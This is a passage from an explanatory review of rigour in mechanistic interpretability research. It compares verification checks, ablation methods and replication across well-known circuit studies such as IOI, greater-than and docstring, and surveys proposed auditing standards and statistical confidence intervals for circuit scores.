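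Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which studied shuffles of five and six objects. They argued that the networks sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles of five objects that move object 1 to position 3, and compute the answer from those classes. They too reported that tests confirmed their account.

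A simple example suggests how both accounts could pass the same test. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if card 1 moves to position 3, and a 0 there otherwise. That entry also shows whether the shuffle belongs to the class of shuffles that move card 1 to position 3. If a test keeps only the information in such matrices and the network's performance holds, the result supports both accounts. To tell them apart, researchers have to test how the network combines the entries.

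In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue that the field needs shared auditing standards. Both papers had passed peer review. By their account, it took a third paper to establish that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made the two hard to compare.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

That third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, used a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

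Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation of how the model works allows a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once. Suppose the weights imply that, for a group of inputs, the main mechanism puts the right answer at least 4 logits ahead, and the rest of the model can reduce this lead by at most 3. The model must then be right on every input in the group. If the rest of the model could reduce the lead by 5, the proof couldn't count those inputs as correct, even if the model gets them all right.

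When an explanation is used to prove a bound on a model's performance, a false explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, can give a false explanation a perfect score. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that a proof must assume the worst case for every small effect the explanation omits, and these worst-case errors add up quickly.

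Wu and colleagues found further structure in the group networks and turned their combined explanation into such a proof. For shuffles of five objects, the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, so the bounds favor the combined explanation in a way the earlier ablations could not. The weaker bounds for the other 55% could mean that the explanation is wrong for those networks or only that the worst-case allowances are too generous.

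## Which checks were common and which were missing

A proof like Wu and colleagues' needs a network small enough to analyse weight by weight. Language models are too large for that, so researchers have to rely on a mixture of weaker checks, and few studies include all of them. The table shows which of eleven checks appear in six community studies from 2022 and 2023.

Three of the studies propose circuits: the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues, the greater-than paper by Hanna and colleagues, and the docstring paper by Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Two others each explain a single attention head. McDougall and colleagues cover copy suppression in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, and the MATS follow-up to the docstring project covers head 1.4. The sixth study is about the "an" neuron.

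The six papers were chosen to cover different kinds of claim and are not a random sample. All are well known and have a link to Redwood or Neel Nanda. Less visible work probably included fewer checks.

| Check | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than | "An" neuron | Head 1.4 | Copy suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score for the whole explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
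| Completeness test | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Random or naive baseline | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Variation across prompts | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inputs outside the discovery set | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second model or seed | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Prediction tested on behaviour | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
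| Stated gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Released code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Independent replication | Partly | Partly | Partly | None known | None known | Partly |

"Partly" means the researchers ran a limited version of the check or applied it to only part of the claim. A dash means the status is unclear. Several marks are judgement calls, and another reader might move some of them by one step.

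### What the pattern looks like

Every team intervened on the model rather than relying only on attention patterns or top-activating texts. The tests ranged in scale from a single pair of prompts for the "an" neuron to ordinary web text for copy suppression.

Baselines were fairly common too, but they differed in strength. Heimersheim and Janiak compared their circuit's accuracy with guessing, an easy standard to beat. Hanna and colleagues tried other circuits of similar size and in similar layers. Alternatives that shared no attention heads or no MLP layers with the published circuit scored very low. If an alternative kept at least one route from the input through a head and an MLP layer to the output, its score rose with each further component it shared. These results show that the choice of components matters, but they don't rule out a better circuit of the same size, because the team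 did not search for one.

Only Wang and colleagues ran a proper completeness test, and their circuit failed the hardest version of it. Hanna and colleagues used a weaker test, which corrupted the whole circuit at once.

The spread of results across prompts was often missing. On the greater-than task, the full model's score averages 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points across 10,000 sentences. Hanna and colleagues report the circuit's mean, 72.7%, without a standard deviation, so readers can't tell whether the circuit scores about nine points lower on every sentence or much lower on a few.

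No study gets a full "yes" for testing a second model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that, as in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly influence the answer. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, so the larger model may work differently. McDougall and colleagues repeated one of their weight-based experiments on every head in GPT-2 medium, and also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. The Pythia result is more useful than one from a second GPT-2 model because Pythia models, unlike GPT-2, were trained without dropout and use separate matrices for reading and writing tokens. Copy suppression therefore can't depend entirely on dropout or on a shared matrix.

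The docstring project shows how comparing two models can raise questions about a circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the task because a four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model couldn't, but the circuit they found seemed to need only three layers. A reader asked why the smaller model failed, and Heimersheim and Janiak replied that it seemed to be a coincidence and that three-layer models with MLPs could do the task. Nanda, who had trained the models, thought the three-layer one might have had too little data or capacity.

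Tests on new inputs are most informative when authors also publish the failures. Hanna and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small always repeats the starting number after prompts like "1732 is smaller than 17", although its greater-than circuit could solve the task. The model used a different set of heads and MLP layers on that and several other mathematical prompts. These results limit the claim to a circuit for some greater-than prompts, not for comparing numbers in general.

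### What counts as a replication

The three circuits are rated "partly" for replication because other researchers re-scored them using the published lists of components. Re-scoring checks the reported scores, but it can't show whether a new search would find the same components.

Conmy and colleagues' automated search comes closer to independent replication. One of its authors also worked on the IOI paper and another on the docstring circuit, so its results on those two tasks are not fully independent. Hanna and colleagues, who found the greater-than circuit by hand, were not involved in the search, and it kept only connections they had already found. This is the best replication of any circuit in the table, though Hanna and colleagues supplied the task and the corrupted prompts.

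*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025) tried to reproduce and reconcile three earlier studies, including McDougall and colleagues' study of copy suppression. On prompts that contradict facts the model has learned, the heads that promote the true answer seemed to do so by suppressing copies in general, which fits the original account. But these experiments tested a different situation from the original study, so they support its account more than they support its 76.9% figure.

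### Causal scrubbing, automated search and large laboratories

Other well-known studies have similar strengths and omissions. Redwood's two causal scrubbing experiments tested much more detailed hypotheses than any study in the table, but each covered only one small model, and the induction team never scored its final hypothesis on fresh text. Conmy and colleagues had better controls, including compiled models and models with reset weights, although the ablation mismatch weakened the compiled-model control.

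Large laboratories also left out checks, despite having more compute. OpenAI mostly used correlation to score its neuron explanations, and Google DeepMind tested self-repair on a single set of factual prompts. Other researchers then filled some of the gaps. Lee and colleagues reran OpenAI's pipeline, and Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on ordinary text.

### Seven studies, seven ablation methods

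Every team ran ablations, but no two of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared defined an ablation in the same way.

Two of the seven come from academic work that preceded or ran alongside the community's. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues restored the activations of individual heads and neurons at every token position to study gender bias. Meng and colleagues restored whole layers at selected positions in their 2022 study of factual recall. Wang and colleagues did the reverse in the IOI paper, replacing the heads outside their circuit with averages at selected positions.

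ACDC, the greater-than paper and Nanda and colleagues' study of athletes' sports tested circuits in similar ways. All three worked with heads and MLP layers and replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt. But ACDC cut individual connections, whereas the other two cut whole paths. The sports study, unlike the greater-than paper, took token positions into account.

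The seventh is the docstring circuit. Miller and colleagues list it among the studies that restore clean activations in a corrupted run, but Heimersheim and Janiak describe writing corrupted activations into the clean run. In their final test, they resampled every head outside the circuit. The study still matches none of the others because it resampled whole heads and left connections alone, so the count remains seven. The apparent mix-up suggests that even specialists can struggle to recover a procedure from a write-up.

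The IOI and docstring studies also used one method to find their circuits and another to score them, and the metrics differed across studies.

### Reasons the researchers gave

Wang and colleagues said they left out several weight analyses of the duplicate-token and induction heads because they ran out of time. The team that studied head 1.4 said it had put speed of publication first but was confident in its main claims.

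Limited compute also restricted what researchers could run. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of their circuit for completeness, and Miller and colleagues left out tests of whole paths. Hanna and colleagues used 490 sentences to search for their circuit, though they had 10,000 for the final evaluation.

A lack of software also contributed to the missing checks. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to test their circuit by resampling every connection outside it, and they asked for collaborators to help build this into TransformerLens. They planned to run a causal scrubbing test afterward. Miller and colleagues ran the connection-level test in 2024 and released AutoCircuit, a library for such experiments. They reported that it was much faster than the official ACDC code on a two-layer model with half a million parameters.

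Some projects left out checks that were outside their scope. Heimersheim and Janiak did not use other kinds of text to look for heads that docstring prompts can't reveal, and Hanna and colleagues left a full comparison of circuits across tasks to later work.

Lan and colleagues say there is no shared standard. They don't blame the community, since they think a new field benefits from working freely before anyone knows which practices are good. They also say that leading experts check their work rigorously in-house and that other researchers lack this assurance, but they offer no measurements to support the contrast.

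None of these reasons explains why the spread in scores across prompts was missing. Anyone who has averaged a circuit's score over a set of prompts already has the individual scores, so reporting their standard deviation takes one more line of code.

### Candid disclosure

All six teams stated gaps in their work, often prominently. Heimersheim and Janiak put their circuit's modest score at the top of their post. They also reported that the full model does better without two of its heads, a result that makes the circuit look worse and that a less careful team could have left out.

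Hanna and colleagues published evidence against the attractive explanation that the model compares numbers by using the ordered years in its activations. Besides removing the directions that carry this order, they used a technique called LEACE to erase linearly detectable information about the starting year from the heads' outputs. The model's score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. McDougall and two co-authors published a companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, with sections on the project's limitations and what they had learned from it.

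The docstring post left open how head 1.4 could play two roles, which led the MATS team to study that question.

Some useful information appeared only because a reader asked. In the comments on the docstring post, the authors explained that they had run nearly all their experiments in both patching directions and published the plots that contained all the information. They also described once replacing the token "param" with "arg" on the mistaken assumption that the two were equivalent, which gave confusing results because the model treats "param" specially. Neither detail was in the main text, although both matter to anyone repeating the work.

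### Proposed standards

In a June 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues propose collecting this kind of information on a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms, and revise them at any time. They call this continuous reviewing and want it to complement peer review. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

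Under their first guidelines, which cover familiar problems, researchers should test explanations on held-out and altered inputs, report unfavourable cases, run their methods on random models or scrambled labels, and back up correlations with interventions. The six studies suggest that this last check was already normal practice by 2023. None of the six ran its analysis on a randomised model, although the ACDC paper did something similar with its reset models.

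Lan and colleagues compare their proposal to MIAME, which lists the minimum information biologists must report about microarray experiments. A similar list for circuits could include the six ablation choices, the metric, the number of prompts and the spread of scores. It would add little work, and it would have prevented much of the confusion over the seven studies. The platform would be harder to establish because it depends on people taking part, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

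Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses a narrower problem. Researchers usually report a circuit's score as a single number, without saying how much it might change with a different sample of prompts. Asiaee treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions. If each test gives a result between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, a simple 95% interval is the observed average plus or minus

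√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

This formula gives about ±19 percentage points for 50 tests and ±4.3 for 1,000. Heimersheim and Janiak say they used 50 prompts for all their experiments. If that includes the final test, the interval around their circuit's 42% accuracy runs from 23% to 61%. This range excludes the 17% expected from guessing but includes the full model's 56%. The formula is conservative, and comparing the circuit with the model prompt by prompt could give a narrower interval.

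The formula fails if researchers check results as they arrive and stop when they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee's solution divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after *n* tests is proportional to 1/n², so the total never exceeds 5%, however long the experiment runs. This makes the interval wider, about ±9.5 points after 1,000 tests.

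Researchers also tend to look harder where they have already found failures, which makes a plain average too pessimistic. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the target set, but the researcher uses it in 25.5% of tests because it has failed before. Each of those tests gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.255, or about 0.04, so together they still count for 1% of the average. The researcher can therefore look for counterexamples without changing the quantity the score estimates. A more elaborate version of the method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments, which covered networks that read handwritten digits and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

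An interval of this kind describes uncertainty about an average for one chosen test. It doesn't show which ablation to use, and two teams using different ablations could both report narrow intervals that don't overlap. Asiaee's formula for patching also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which would hide the overshoot that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit.

Common benchmarks remove the choice of test by giving everyone the same one. Lan and colleagues cite MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, which ranks methods for finding circuits on a fixed set of tasks. InterpBench does the same with purpose-built models. These benchmarks make methods comparable, but they do little for someone who claims to have found a circuit for a new behaviour, because that behaviour won't be among the tasks.

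Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to fill that gap with a software library. They argue that much circuit research has stayed on a few standard tasks, such as IOI, because it needs matching clean and corrupted prompts, which already exist for those tasks. Their library uses templates to build these pairs from a user's own data. It then runs six checks on a circuit and compares it with matched baselines, because a single faithfulness score depends too much on the ablation. The team has tested six of the library's thirteen search algorithms on several model families, and the other seven only on GPT-2 and the IOI task.
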